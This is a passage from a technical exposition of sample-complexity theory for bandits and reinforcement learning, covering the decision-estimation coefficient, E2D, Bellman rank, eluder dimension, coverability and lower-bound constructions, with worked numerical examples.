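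Neither bound grows with T. The errors can stay this small because Est includes only errors about the decisions the learner plays. In the problem with a prize behind one of a thousand doors, suppose that k doors remain unopened. The estimate gives each of them a 1/k chance of hiding the prize, so if the learner opens an empty one, the squared distance between the estimate and the truth for that door is about 1/k. If the first five hundred doors are empty, their total error is only about 0.7, and the round in which the learner finds the prize adds at most 2. The learner therefore predicts well at almost every door it opens, even though it doesn't know where the prize is. The coefficient accounts for the length of the search, and it is large because opening one door gives so little information about the others.

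For an infinite class, Foster and colleagues choose a finite set of models such that every model in the class is within Hellinger distance ε of one in the set for every decision. The estimation complexity is then ε²T plus the logarithm of the set's size, minimized over ε. For a class with d free parameters, this logarithm is about d·log(1/ε). With d = 10 and T = 10,000, setting ε = 0.01 gives an estimation complexity of about 46 + 1 = 47, ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors.

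### Choosing γ for a bandit

Consider a bandit with A = 10 arms, a class of 1,000 models and T = 10,000 rounds. Ignoring constants, the coefficient is A/γ and the estimation error is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so the regret bound is

10 · 10,000/γ + 6.9·γ.

The bound is again smallest when the two terms are equal, at γ = √(100,000/6.9) ≈ 120. Each term is then about 831, and the bound is about 1,660, or 0.17 per round. A γ ten times too small or too large raises the bound to about 8,400. The learner has to fix γ before it starts, so this choice requires knowing T and a bound on the coefficient.

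The sharper value (A − 1)/(4γ) for the coefficient gives γ ≈ 57 and a bound of about 790. Without it, the bound exceeds T for roughly the first 280 rounds and is vacuous there, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. If the class contains every combination of ten means, the estimation complexity is 47 instead of 6.9, and this bound rises from 1,660 to about 4,300.

### MDPs with finitely many states

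The same scheme works for MDPs with S states, A actions and horizon H if their coefficient is small. Foster and colleagues prove that the coefficient is at most 26·H²SA/γ when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. They first reverse the order of play, which doesn't change the value of the game under mild conditions. The opponent now commits to a probability distribution μ over models, and the learner then chooses its policies knowing μ. The learner therefore only needs a good reply to each μ. In the proof, it draws a model from μ and plays the best policy for that model, a rule called posterior sampling.

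The proof then bounds the regret of this reply by the information it yields. A policy's value under M differs from its value under the reference by at most the sum of the differences in the one-step transition and reward laws, averaged over the states the policy visits in the reference. The best policy for M may concentrate on states where M and the reference differ, while the learner usually plays a policy that suits some other model. But each step has only SA state-action pairs, and the learner's policies together visit every pair as often, on average, as the best policies do. Relating the two sets of visits introduces a factor of SA per step, or HSA in total. Passing from one-step differences to the distance between whole trajectories introduces another factor of H.

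For ten states, two actions and five steps, the bound is 13,000/γ. It has the right dependence on S and A, but the argument doesn't give a learner the distribution it needs in step 2, because posterior sampling responds to a μ the opponent has already chosen, whereas the learner in E2D has to choose before the opponent does.

### When the estimate is a mixture

The estimate from exponential weights lies in the convex hull co(ℳ), so for MDPs it is generally a mixture. In the example of the lamp with two possible wirings, the first estimate is the mixture in which a fair coin chooses the wiring, even if the learner knows that the true wiring never changes. The proof can use such an estimate only if the coefficient is also small at mixtures. The bound of 26·H²SA/γ applies to every reference model, including mixtures, so the regret guarantee still holds.

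The explicit strategy that Foster and colleagues give for step 2 does need the estimate to be an MDP. For every step h, state s and action a, the learner finds the policy with the highest value, under the estimate, of

(chance of taking action a in state s at step h) / (2HSA + η·(shortfall from the best policy)),

where η = γ/(21H²). This favours policies that are likely to reach the chosen state and action without giving up much reward. The learner then applies inverse gap weighting to these HSA policies and the estimated best one. In the example with ten states, two actions and five steps, this leaves 101 policies to choose from. The strategy holds the opponent's payoff below 95·H³SA/γ, and the learner can compute it in polynomial time by linear programming.

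The linear program uses the probability of each state and action at each step. In an MDP, these probabilities at one step determine the state probabilities at the next. This fails in the mixture of lamps, where whether a left press leaves the lamp on also depends on earlier presses. One way to keep the estimate an MDP is to average the candidates' transition probabilities separately at every step, as in a linear mixture MDP. Foster and colleagues use an estimation method that always returns an MDP. Its total error is, up to logarithms, of order HS²A, the number of transition probabilities in the model.

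Chen and colleagues avoid the mixture in a different way. Their learner keeps the weights as a probability distribution over models, and the penalty in the game is the average distance to a model drawn from that distribution, so every model in the calculation is an MDP. Suppose the true wiring of the lamp is direct and the two wirings have equal weights. For three left presses, the squared distance from the truth to the mixture is 0.59, while the average squared distance to the two wirings is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. The average distance is always at least as large as the distance to the mixture, so the learner gets more credit for information in the game but has a larger estimation error to control.

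To control it, they update the weights more cautiously, raising the probability of each observation to a power below ½. Their theorem uses the power ⅓, so if one model gave the observation half as much probability as another, its weight falls by a factor of 1.26 relative to the other's, instead of 2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most T times the coefficient, plus 10γ·log(|ℳ|/δ).

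The resulting rates, which omit constants and logarithms, are far from the best possible. The last column gives the number of episodes needed for an average regret of 0.1 with ten states, two actions and five steps.

| Method | Regret | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| E2D with a distribution over models (Chen and colleagues) | √(H³S³A²T) | 50 million |
| E2D with the explicit strategy (Foster and colleagues) | √(H⁴S³A²T) | 250 million |
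| Optimal algorithm | √(HSAT) | 10,000 |

Most of the gap comes from the estimation term, because E2D estimates every transition probability. Chen and colleagues expected this kind of loss, since their method does not use the special structure of finite-state problems.

### Other learning goals

The proof barely depends on the fact that the first term in the game is regret. Chen and colleagues replace it with any non-negative, convex measure of how far the learner's output falls short of its goal. In the generalised coefficient, the learner picks an exploration distribution p_exp and an output p_out, and the game has the value

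min over p_exp and p_out, max over M in ℳ, of [ shortfall of p_out in M − γ · average information from p_exp ].

The algorithm solves this game in every round, plays a policy drawn from p_exp, and updates its weights over models. At the end it returns the average of its T outputs. By convexity, the shortfall of this average is at most the mean of the T individual shortfalls. Dividing the bound from the earlier argument by T then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final shortfall is at most the generalised coefficient plus 10γ·log(|ℳ|/δ)/T.

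For PAC learning, the generalised coefficient is the PAC coefficient from the previous section. If it equals d/γ, about d·log|ℳ|/ε² episodes are enough to reduce the shortfall to ε. Ignoring constants, this is about 6,900 episodes for d = 10, a thousand models and ε = 0.1. The minimisation also produces the exploration policy, which designers of earlier PAC algorithms often built by hand, for example by adding random actions.

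In reward-free exploration, the agent explores without seeing rewards. It then receives a reward function and has to return a good policy for it without further interaction. This is useful when designers expect to revise the reward several times. In the corresponding game, the learner chooses p_exp before it knows the reward function and p_out afterwards. The estimation term contains only the logarithm of the number of transition models, so it doesn't grow with the number of possible reward functions. For finite-state MDPs, the method needs on the order of S³A²H³/ε² episodes, compared with S²A/ε² times a polynomial in H for a specialised algorithm.

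A more demanding goal is to estimate the environment accurately under every policy. An agent that achieves this can also handle any reward function by planning in its estimated model. Correspondingly, Chen and colleagues prove that the reward-free coefficient at γ is at most twice the model-estimation coefficient at γ/2.

With preference feedback, the learner plays two policies per round and sees their trajectories, but instead of a reward it receives one bit indicating which trajectory a judge prefers. The regret for a round is the sum of the margins over 50% by which the strongest rival policy would beat each of the two. If that rival would win 70% of comparisons against each, the regret is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The coefficient for this goal is at most twice the largest ordinary regret coefficient, at γ/2, over problems in which the learner tries to beat a fixed, known opponent and gets reward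 1 when it wins. By this measure, learning from preferences is not much harder than learning to beat a known opponent in the worst case.

For all these goals, Chen and colleagues also prove that a small coefficient is necessary. In the PAC-type problems, their upper and lower bounds on the number of episodes differ by a factor of log|ℳ|/ε, up to constants and further logarithms. With a thousand models and ε = 0.1, log|ℳ|/ε is about 69.

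### Computing the decisions

The regret bound shows that a low-regret algorithm exists, but it does not limit the computation between episodes. In step 2, the learner minimises over distributions on all policies. With ten states, two actions and five steps, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, policies that pick one action for each state and step. Exponential weights need one weight per model, so a class with a log-size of 100 would need about 10⁴³ weights. Value-based variants, such as the one in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025), use value functions instead of full models.

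Some later work assumes the game can be solved. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026), for example, assumes a subroutine that returns an approximate solution in each round. Chen and colleagues leave the computational efficiency of their algorithms to future work.

Efficient versions exist for some classes. Inverse gap weighting takes time proportional to the number of arms, and the linear programs for finite-state MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. According to *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (2026), E2D has led to many practical algorithms, especially for contextual bandits, in which the learner sees a description of the situation before it chooses an arm. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, develops contextual bandit algorithms whose regret guarantees and computing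 time don't depend on the number of arms, and reports strong results on real datasets with millions of arms.

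## Upper-bound proofs from the structure of the environment

The bound on the DEC for finite-state MDPs grows with the number of states, so it is not useful for a robot whose camera almost never records the same image twice. Such a robot can still learn quickly if a simple mechanism generates the images. Theorists have defined several measures of such structure, most of them before the DEC appeared. When any of these measures is small, the agent's predictions can be wrong in only a few independent ways, and a version of the DEC is also small.

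Most of these measures concern agents that learn value functions. For every step h, state s and action a, the optimal value function Q⋆ gives the average reward still to come if the agent takes a and then acts optimally. The agent has a class 𝒬 of candidates, and realizability now means that Q⋆ belongs to 𝒬. The greedy policy π_Q of a candidate Q takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. A small class is not enough for fast learning. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) restate a lower bound of order Aᴴ episodes that holds even when log|𝒬| is small.

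### Bellman errors and Bellman rank

Under Q⋆, the value of an action equals the average of its reward plus the best value at the next state. This is the Bellman equation. For any other candidate the two sides may differ, and the difference is the Bellman error:

Q_h(s, a) − average of [ r + max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′) ].

In a three-step combination lock, a candidate might predict a total reward of 1 but give the wrong action the highest value at the second state. At the first step, the predicted value is 1, the reward is 0 and the next predicted value is 1, so the error is 0. At the second step, the predicted value is again 1, but the agent gets no reward and lands in the dead end, where the candidate's value is 0, so the error is 1.

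Let V_Q be the total reward that Q predicts at the start, and let ℰ_h(Q, π) be the average Bellman error of Q at step h when the agent follows π up to that step and then takes Q's preferred action. The predicted values at successive steps cancel, which leaves

V_Q − f(π_Q) = ℰ₁(Q, π_Q) + … + ℰ_H(Q, π_Q).

If a candidate overestimates the value of its own policy by 0.3 over five steps, its average error is at least 0.06 at one of those steps, and running the policy will reveal that error.

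For each step, these errors form a matrix with a row for every candidate Q and a column for every policy π_Q′. The Bellman rank d is the largest rank of these H matrices. In an MDP with S states it is at most S, because each entry is a sum over states of the probability that π_Q′ reaches the state times the error of Q in that state. The Bellman rank can be much smaller than the number of observations. If a robot moves among a hundred cells and its candidates depend only on the current image, Jiang and colleagues show that the Bellman rank is at most a hundred, however many images there are.

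### Why the errors run out

The algorithm OLIVE, from the same paper, repeatedly picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted total reward and plays its greedy policy. If the errors along that policy are close to zero, it stops and returns the policy. Otherwise it finds a time step with a large average error and discards every candidate whose average error on the states this policy reaches at that step is not close to zero.

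Suppose the agent could be in one of three rooms at a given step, and there is no sampling noise. The first candidate's policy reaches rooms 1 and 2 with probability ½ each. Its errors in the three rooms are 0.4, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.2, so OLIVE discards it, along with every other candidate whose errors in rooms 1 and 2 don't cancel. One remaining candidate has errors 0.3, −0.3 and 0, and its policy always goes to room 1, so its average error is 0.3. OLIVE discards every candidate with an error in room 1, and those that remain have zero error in both rooms. A third candidate may still have an error of 0.5 in room 3, which its policy reaches with probability ⅕. Once OLIVE discards every candidate with an error in room 3, no errors are left at this step, even if the class started with a million candidates.

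The general argument uses the same algebra. Bellman rank d means that ℰ_h(Q, π_Q′) is the inner product of two vectors, x(Q′) and w(Q), each with d entries. Any candidate Q that OLIVE picks has passed all earlier tests, so w(Q) has inner product 0 with every earlier x. If Q fails its own test at step h, the inner product of w(Q) and x(Q) is not 0, so x(Q) cannot be a linear combination of the earlier vectors. There can therefore be at most d such failures per step, or dH in total. OLIVE never eliminates Q⋆ because its errors are zero. When OLIVE stops, the chosen policy's value equals its candidate's prediction, which is at least Q⋆'s prediction, so the policy is optimal.

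The last step depends on picking the most optimistic candidate. Suppose one action always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0, and a candidate assigns both the value 0 and breaks ties in favour of the second. Its policy always gets reward 0, as the candidate predicts, so an agent that tested this candidate first would have no reason to discard it.

With real data the averages are noisy, so Jiang and colleagues replace the linear-independence argument with one about volumes. The number of failures is still about dH, up to logarithmic factors, and each round of elimination takes about H²dA·log|𝒬|/ε² episodes, for a total of order d²H³A·log|𝒬|/ε². For d = 10, five steps, two actions, a thousand candidates and ε = 0.1, that is about 17 million episodes, ignoring constants.

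### Eluder dimensions, bilinear classes and coverability

Russo and Van Roy (2013) defined the eluder dimension for a class of functions, without reference to an MDP. A point is independent of earlier points if two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ noticeably at the new one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of those before it, so that its value could still be a surprise. For linear functions of d features, it is about d. If a prize is behind one of a thousand doors and the class has one function for each possible location, the dimension is 999, because the next door's contents remain uncertain until 999 doors have been found empty.

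Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, apply the same count to Bellman errors. Their points are the distributions over states and actions that policies produce. A new distribution is independent if some candidate has a small average error under every earlier distribution but a large one under the new distribution. The Bellman-eluder dimension is at most the Bellman rank, up to a logarithmic factor. It is also at most the eluder dimension of 𝒬 if 𝒬 is complete, meaning that the average reward plus best next value, computed from any candidate in the class, is also a function in the class. Completeness is stronger than realizability, and adding candidates to a class can destroy it.

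Their algorithm GOLF keeps all candidates that fit the past data almost as well as possible, and plays the greedy policy of the most optimistic one. The proof bounds the sum of the candidates' errors instead of counting failures as OLIVE's proof does. Suppose that in every round the current candidate's squared average errors under all earlier policies add up to at most β. Then over K rounds, the candidates' average errors under their own policies add up to at most order √(dβK), where d is the Bellman-eluder dimension. With d = 10, β = 7 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 840, or 0.084 per round. Summing over the H steps gives regret of order H√(dK·log|𝒬|). This corresponds to H²d·log|𝒬|/ε² episodes, or about 170,000 for the numbers used with OLIVE. Unlike OLIVE, GOLF needs completeness.

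*Bilinear Classes* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the Bellman rank differently. In a bilinear class, the inner product of x(Q) and w(Q) only has to bound the Bellman error from above, and the agent may estimate the inner products with some quantity other than the Bellman error, provided it can do so for all candidates from the same data. Bilinear classes therefore include model-based problems such as linear mixture MDPs. They also include problems where Q⋆ and the optimal state values are both linear in known features, although linearity of Q⋆ alone does not prevent exponential sample complexity.

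Coverability starts from a question about learning from a fixed dataset. Such learning works well if the data contain everything that any policy might visit. In Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, the coverability coefficient is

C = min over μ, max over policies π, steps h and pairs (s, a), of d^π_h(s, a) / μ_h(s, a),

where d^π_h(s, a) is the chance that π visits the pair at step h and μ is any data distribution. At a single step, the best μ is proportional to the highest chance with which any policy can visit each pair, and the ratio then equals the sum of these highest chances. In the twenty-step lock, the agent can be at the current chain state or in the dead end, with two actions in each, so C = 4. If the lock displayed each state as one of a million random photographs, a policy could reach any given photograph only one time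 in a million, and the sum would still be 4.

Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF's regret is of order H√(C·T·log|𝒬|), up to logarithms, for a complete class. The agent doesn't have to know μ or receive data from it. Covering only the best policy would not be enough for such a bound, because a distribution that covers it exists in every MDP, including those that take exponentially long to learn.

### Learnable classes with a large measure

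A small value of any of these measures is sufficient for fast learning under the right assumptions on 𝒬, but none of them has to be small. Jin and colleagues construct problems with a Bellman-eluder dimension of at most 5 in which both the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are arbitrarily large. Xie and colleagues show that the Bellman-eluder dimension does not capture coverability optimally, and propose a measure that covers both, the sequential extrapolation coefficient.

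The "cheating code" bandit shows one reason for such gaps. The eluder dimension measures the longest possible sequence of surprises. With 1,024 ordinary arms, the bandit's eluder dimension is at least 1,023, because a learner that tries them in order can be surprised at almost every one. But the DEC stays small because the learner can choose the ten code arms instead.

Factored MDPs are a less artificial case. Their state consists of many variables, each depending on only a few others. Twenty switches have about a million joint states, but if each switch's next setting depends only on two other switches and on which of two actions is taken, 160 probabilities describe the whole system. The optimal value function can still be very complicated. Du and colleagues cite a proof that value-based algorithms such as OLIVE need exponentially many episodes on some factored MDPs, so the Bellman rank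 and the Bellman-eluder dimension must both be large for those MDPs. Model-based algorithms learn factored MDPs efficiently, and bilinear classes include them.

Sample-efficient algorithms exist for nearly deterministic MDPs in which Q⋆ is linear and the best action is clearly better than the rest. But according to Du and colleagues, neither bilinear classes nor the Bellman-eluder dimension captures deterministic MDPs with linear Q⋆.

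### The price of estimating a whole model

The E2D regret bound contains the logarithm of the number of models because the algorithm estimates the probability of every observation. An agent that learns only a value function may not need most of this information. Suppose a robot has a thousand candidate descriptions of its task, and a screen in the room flickers according to one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible rules without affecting the rewards or the robot's movements. The logarithm of the number of models is about 700. The candidate value functions do not depend on the screen, so there are at most a thousand of them, and the logarithm of that number is about 7. The E2D bound grows with the square root of the logarithm, so the screen makes the bound about ten times larger and multiplies the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given accuracy by about a hundred.

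Squared Bellman errors, which the agent can estimate without a model, cannot simply replace the Hellinger distance in the DEC, as the lock shows. Suppose the current guess is the value function that is 0 everywhere. Any policy that fails to open the lock earns 0, which matches the guess, so its Bellman error is 0 at every step. Only one of the 2ᴴ action sequences gives evidence against the guess. The opponent can therefore choose a lock that the learner is unlikely to open, causing regret close to 1 with almost no penalty. A model-based learner does better because it also observes where each attempt went wrong.

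*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) proves this for the class of MDPs with two states and two actions. With squared average Bellman errors as the penalty, the ordinary coefficient is at least of order min{2ᴴ/γ, 1} at some reference model. For H = 20 steps and γ = 10,000, the coefficient is of order 1, as large as if the learner observed nothing.

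### The optimistic DEC

Their solution changes one term of the game. The learner's current knowledge is a distribution ρ over value functions, and the optimistic DEC is

max over ρ, min over p, max over M, of the average over π ∼ p and Q ∼ ρ of [ V_Q − fᴹ(π) − γ·D(Q, M, π) ],

where D is the sum over steps of the squared average Bellman errors of Q when the agent plays π in M. The predicted value V_Q stands where the ordinary DEC has the best value in the opponent's model. For the lock and the guess of 0, the opponent now gains nothing, since V_Q is 0 and no policy earns less.

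The regret of a round is the sum of V⋆ − V_Q and V_Q − f⋆(π), where V⋆ is the best value in the true environment. The game bounds only the second term. To keep the first term small, the estimation method uses exponential weights with a bonus proportional to V_Q/γ, which favors higher predictions among candidates that fit the data equally well. The regret bound is T times the optimistic DEC plus γ times an estimation error that includes the shortfall V⋆ − V_Q.

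A short calculation links this coefficient to coverability. It follows a proof in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, and takes the average of the squared Bellman error as the penalty, which a learner with a complete class can estimate. The learner draws Q from ρ and plays π_Q. At a given step, let d_Q(x) be the chance that π_Q visits the state-action pair x, let d̄(x) be the average of d_Q(x) over ρ, and let e_Q(x) be the Bellman error of Q at x in the opponent's model. For every x,

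d_Q(x)·e_Q(x) ≤ d_Q(x)² / (4γ·d̄(x)) + γ·d̄(x)·e_Q(x)².

Summed over x, the left side is the amount by which Q overestimates its own policy at this step. The last term becomes γ times the squared error of Q on data from an independently drawn policy, which is the quantity subtracted in the game. In the remaining term, d_Q(x) is at most C·μ(x), and the average of d_Q(x)/d̄(x) over ρ is 1, so the sum of d_Q(x)²/d̄(x) is at most C on average. Summing over the H steps bounds the coefficient by HC/(4γ). For the twenty-step lock with γ = 1,000, this bound is 0.02.

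For bilinear classes with d-dimensional vectors, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound of order Hd/γ when the estimates use data from the played policy π_Q. Some problems need a separate exploration policy, for example one that takes a random action at step h. The learner then gives up reward to collect data, and the bound rises to order √(H²d/γ).

In both cases posterior sampling from ρ, with extra exploration where necessary, achieves the bound, but this doesn't work in general. Using the Hellinger distance, Foster and colleagues construct a class of MDPs with S states and three actions on which posterior sampling has regret of at least order min{S, 2^(cH)} for some constant c > 0, while solving the game gives regret of order √(T·log S). They also prove that the optimistic DEC with the Hellinger distance equals the ordinary one up to constants and a term of order 1/γ. Optimism helps with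 Bellman errors because they are asymmetric in the guess and the true model.

The resulting regret for bilinear classes grows like T^(3/4), or T^(5/6) with separate exploration, and depends on log|𝒬| rather than the number of models. Earlier algorithms outside the DEC framework had already achieved a lower rate of T^(2/3).

### Dig-DEC

Liu, Wei and Zimmert's *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient* removes the optimism and puts a second measure of information in its place. Their coefficient, Dig-DEC, stands for "dual information gain". The opponent picks a distribution ν over models, and the game has the value

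max over ρ, min over p, max over ν, of the average of [ fᴹ(π_M) − fᴹ(π) − γ·KL(ν after the outcome, ρ) − γ·D(Q, M, π) ].

The first quantity is again the best value in the opponent's model. In the new term, "ν after the outcome" is the distribution over optimal value functions that someone who knew ν would hold after seeing the episode. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far this distribution is from the learner's ρ.

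On average, the new term is the sum of the information the episode yields about the optimal value function and the divergence between ν and ρ before the episode. The divergence penalizes the opponent for choosing models whose value functions the learner considers unlikely. The average best value under ν can exceed the average prediction under ρ by at most 1/γ plus γ times this divergence, so the learner doesn't need optimistic guesses, and Dig-DEC is at most the optimistic DEC plus 1/γ. The extra 1/γ rarely matters, since the optimistic DEC is usually of order d/γ or larger.

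The table compares how regret grows with T. The second column covers algorithms that use optimism without the DEC, including those of Du, Jin and Xie and their colleagues.

| Problem | Optimism without the DEC | Optimistic DEC | Dig-DEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, played policy supplies the data | T^(2/3) | T^(3/4) | T^(2/3) |
| Bilinear, separate exploration | T^(2/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(7/9) |
| Complete class, played policy supplies the data | √T | T^(2/3) | √T |
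| Constructed three-armed bandit | √T | √T | at most 1 |

Ignoring other factors, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes 10,000 episodes if total regret grows as T^(3/4), 1,000 if it grows as T^(2/3), and 100 if it grows as √T. The improvements in the first three rows come more from better estimation than from the new coefficient. The earlier method estimates a squared average error by playing the same policy for a batch of episodes and squaring the batch average. If the true average is 0 and each episode has variance 1, the squared average of 100 episodes still has an expected value of 0.01. Liu, Wei and Zimmert split the batch into two halves and multiply their averages, which gives an expected value of 0. For complete classes, they change how squared errors are estimated and need no batches.

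The three-armed bandit does separate the coefficients themselves. In the first of its two possible models, the first arm succeeds with probability ½ − Δ and the second with probability ½ + Δ. The second model swaps these probabilities. The third arm's reward is 0 or a small ε with equal probability in the first model, and always ε/2 in the second. A single pull of the third arm therefore identifies the model, but its mean reward is the same in both, so a penalty based on means ignores this information. Liu, Wei and Zimmert prove that the optimistic DEC algorithm never pulls the third arm and has regret of order √T when Δ = 1/(16√T). The Dig-DEC algorithm pulls it in the first round and then always plays the best arm. The advantage grows without limit as T increases, but the example was built for this purpose, and the ordinary DEC with the Hellinger distance would also account for the third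 arm.

### Changing rewards

Removing optimism has a more practical benefit when the transition probabilities stay fixed but an adversary chooses a new reward function for every episode. The optimistic method then requires an explicit estimate of each reward function, which is hard to construct if the agent sees only the rewards it collects. Liu, Wei and Zimmert use Dig-DEC, which requires no such estimate, to prove the first regret bounds below order T for value-based learning in this setting with general transition structures. Regret here is the loss relative to the best fixed policy in hindsight.

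For bilinear classes, the regret grows like T^(5/6), or T^(13/15) with separate exploration. Completeness improves these rates to T^(3/4) and T^(4/5), and the rate is also T^(3/4) for coverable MDPs with a complete class. The rewards must be linear in known features, although their weights may change in every episode. An earlier value-based algorithm achieved T^(3/4) and T^(5/6) for bilinear classes, but it required the entire reward function to be revealed after each episode.

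These rates are slow. At T^(5/6), reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about a million episodes, and at T^(13/15) about 32 million, again ignoring other factors. For general rewards, model-based methods achieve √T regret, or T^(2/3) with separate exploration. Their bounds contain the logarithms of the numbers of transition models and policies, so the value-based bound is better only when these are very large.

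### The gap for value-based learning

Even with fixed rewards, there is a gap between the upper and lower bounds for value-based learning. No algorithm in the comparison by Liu, Wei and Zimmert achieves better than T^(2/3) for general bilinear classes without completeness, whereas the basic lower bound, which holds even for bandits, is √T. The gap in T disappears in at least one important special case, because an algorithm from 2025 achieves √T when Q⋆ and the optimal state values are both linear in known features. With separate exploration, Dig-DEC's T^(7/9) is worse than the T^(2/3) of older optimistic algorithms.

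Replacing log|ℳ| with log|𝒬| in the estimation term lowers the upper bound, but the lower bounds based on the DEC contain neither quantity, so it is also unclear how much of the log|𝒬| term is unavoidable for a value-based learner. In their 2026 paper, Liu, Wei and Zimmert describe the trade-off between estimation and exploration as largely unsolved and leave the fundamental limits of value-based learning to future work.

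## Lower-bound proofs from a family of near-identical environments

The usual way to prove a lower bound is to construct environments that produce almost the same data but reward different decisions. An algorithm that can't distinguish them acts much the same way in all of them, so it does badly in at least one.

### Two environments

The simplest case is a bandit with two arms. In the first environment, arm 1 succeeds with probability ½ + Δ and arm 2 with probability ½ − Δ. The second environment swaps the two arms. In either environment, choosing the worse arm lowers the expected reward by 2Δ.

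Suppose the learner plays 10,000 rounds and Δ = 0.0025. The squared Hellinger distance between the two environments is about 0.000025 per pull, whichever arm the learner chooses, and about 0.24 over all the pulls. The probability of any event therefore differs by at most 0.47 between the environments. If the learner picks arm 2 in a given round with probability x in the first environment, it picks arm 2 with probability at most x + 0.47 in the second, so the probabilities of choosing the wrong arm in the two environments add up to at least 0.53. Each mistake adds 0.005 to the regret, so the two regrets add up to at least 26, and one of them is at least 13. In general, this argument gives a bound of about 0.13√T.

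The proof depends on choosing the right gap Δ. If Δ were ten times larger, 10,000 pulls would almost certainly reveal the environment, and the bound would be close to zero. If Δ were ten times smaller, the environments would be nearly impossible to tell apart, but even a learner that always chose the wrong arm would lose only 5 units of reward.

### An alternative that depends on the algorithm

A proof that a bandit gets harder as the number of arms grows needs more than two environments. Suppose there are ten arms. In the reference environment, every arm succeeds with probability ½, and in a single alternative, arm 7 succeeds slightly more often. An algorithm designed for this pair can ignore eight of the arms, so the proof uses ten alternatives, each of which improves a different arm.

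In the reference environment, a given algorithm divides a million pulls among ten arms, so it pulls at least one of them at most 100,000 times on average. The hard alternative raises that arm's success probability by 0.00079. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of the full million-round record in the two environments is then at most 0.125, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event differs between them by at most 0.25. In the alternative, the algorithm therefore pulls the good arm in at most 10% + 25% = 35% of rounds on average. It loses 0.00079 in each of the other rounds, which number at least 650,000 on average, for a total loss of at least about 510. The same calculation for other numbers of arms (A) and rounds (T) gives regret of order √(AT).

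The proof can choose the environment based on where the algorithm explores, because minimax regret is defined by the worst environment for each algorithm. An algorithm is a complete rule for responding to data, and this rule determines its average behavior in the reference environment. It can react to what it observes, but the data in the hard alternative look almost the same as in the reference. If it spread its pulls differently, it would rarely pull another arm, and the proof would use the alternative that improves that arm. In the DEC game, the environment is also chosen after the learner's strategy.

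### Hard families

Foster and colleagues give general conditions under which a set of models is hard in this way. A reference model M̄ and models M₁, …, M_N form an (α, β, δ)-family if, for every decision π, there are numbers uᵢ(π) and vᵢ(π) between 0 and 1 such that

- the regret of π in Mᵢ is at least α·(1 − uᵢ(π)), and the uᵢ(π) add up to at most N/2;
- D²(Mᵢ(π), M̄(π)) is at most β·vᵢ(π) + δ, and the vᵢ(π) add up to at most 1.

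The first condition prevents any decision from being good in much more than half of the models. Under the second, a decision that reveals a lot about one model reveals little about the others. The number δ allows every decision to give a small amount of information about every model. This δ is not the failure probability in a PAC guarantee.

These conditions give a lower bound on the DEC in a few lines. Suppose the opponent picks one of the N models uniformly at random. Whatever decision the learner makes, its average regret is at least α/2 and the average information is at most β/N + δ. The opponent's best choice is at least as good for it as a random one, so

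dec_γ ≥ α/2 − γ·(β/N + δ).

In the bandit, uᵢ(π) and vᵢ(π) are both 1 if π is arm i and 0 otherwise. If each alternative raises one arm's mean reward by Δ, the models form a (Δ, 3Δ², 0)-family with N = A. For ten arms and γ = 1,000, the bound is Δ/2 − 300Δ². Its maximum is 0.00021, at Δ = 0.00083, and it falls to zero when Δ is twice as large. The maximum equals the bound A/(48γ) from the earlier calculation.

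A combination lock is much harder if the agent sees only the final reward, not the states it passes through. The reference is a lock that never opens, and the family contains all 2ᴴ working locks. A policy's chances of opening the different locks add up to 1. These chances can serve as both uᵢ and vᵢ, with α = 1, β = 2 and δ = 0. For a twenty-step lock and γ = 100,000, the coefficient is at least ½ − 200,000/1,048,576, or about 0.31.

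If the agent also sees the states, the second condition fails. Suppose the reference is one of the working locks. A single action at the first step then distinguishes it from about half of the others, so β would have to be at least N, and the lower bound would be useless.

### Hard families inside larger classes

For a fixed reference model, adding models to a class never lowers the coefficient, because the opponent can ignore the new ones. A lower bound from a hard family therefore holds for every class that contains it, without any analysis of the other models. For example, the class of MDPs with A actions includes those in which only the action taken in the first step affects the reward. These MDPs are equivalent to bandits with A arms, so the whole class has minimax regret of at least order √(AT).

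However, adding decisions can make a problem easier. In the "cheating code" bandit, the 1,024 ordinary arms form a hard family on their own, but each of the ten extra arms gives information about roughly half of the possible best arms. To transfer a lower bound to a larger problem, one has to check both conditions for every decision in the larger problem.

In a linear bandit, the learner chooses a vector π of length at most 1 in d dimensions and receives a reward of +1 or −1 with mean ⟨θ, π⟩, the inner product of π with an unknown vector θ. A single decision can test many coordinates at once. Consider the d models in which θ has a single non-zero coordinate, of size Δ. In the i-th model, the regret of π is Δ(1 − πᵢ), and the information is at most ¾Δ²πᵢ². The squares πᵢ² sum to at most 1, and the absolute values |πᵢ| sum to at most √d, which is at most d/2 when d ≥ 4, so both conditions hold.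 With 100 dimensions, a decision that puts 0.1 on every coordinate earns a tenth of the best mean reward in each model and gives a hundredth of the maximum information about each. Setting Δ = d/(3γ) gives a coefficient of at least d/(12γ), which is the bound that Foster and colleagues state.

For MDPs with finitely many states, the proofs use a family in which the agent first walks down a binary tree by choosing left or right. At a leaf, it can wait or take one of A − 1 other actions. Each of those other actions gives a reward of 1 with probability ½, and nothing the agent does afterwards affects its reward. In each member of the family, this probability is ½ + Δ for one combination of leaf, action and time step. The reference model has no such combination.

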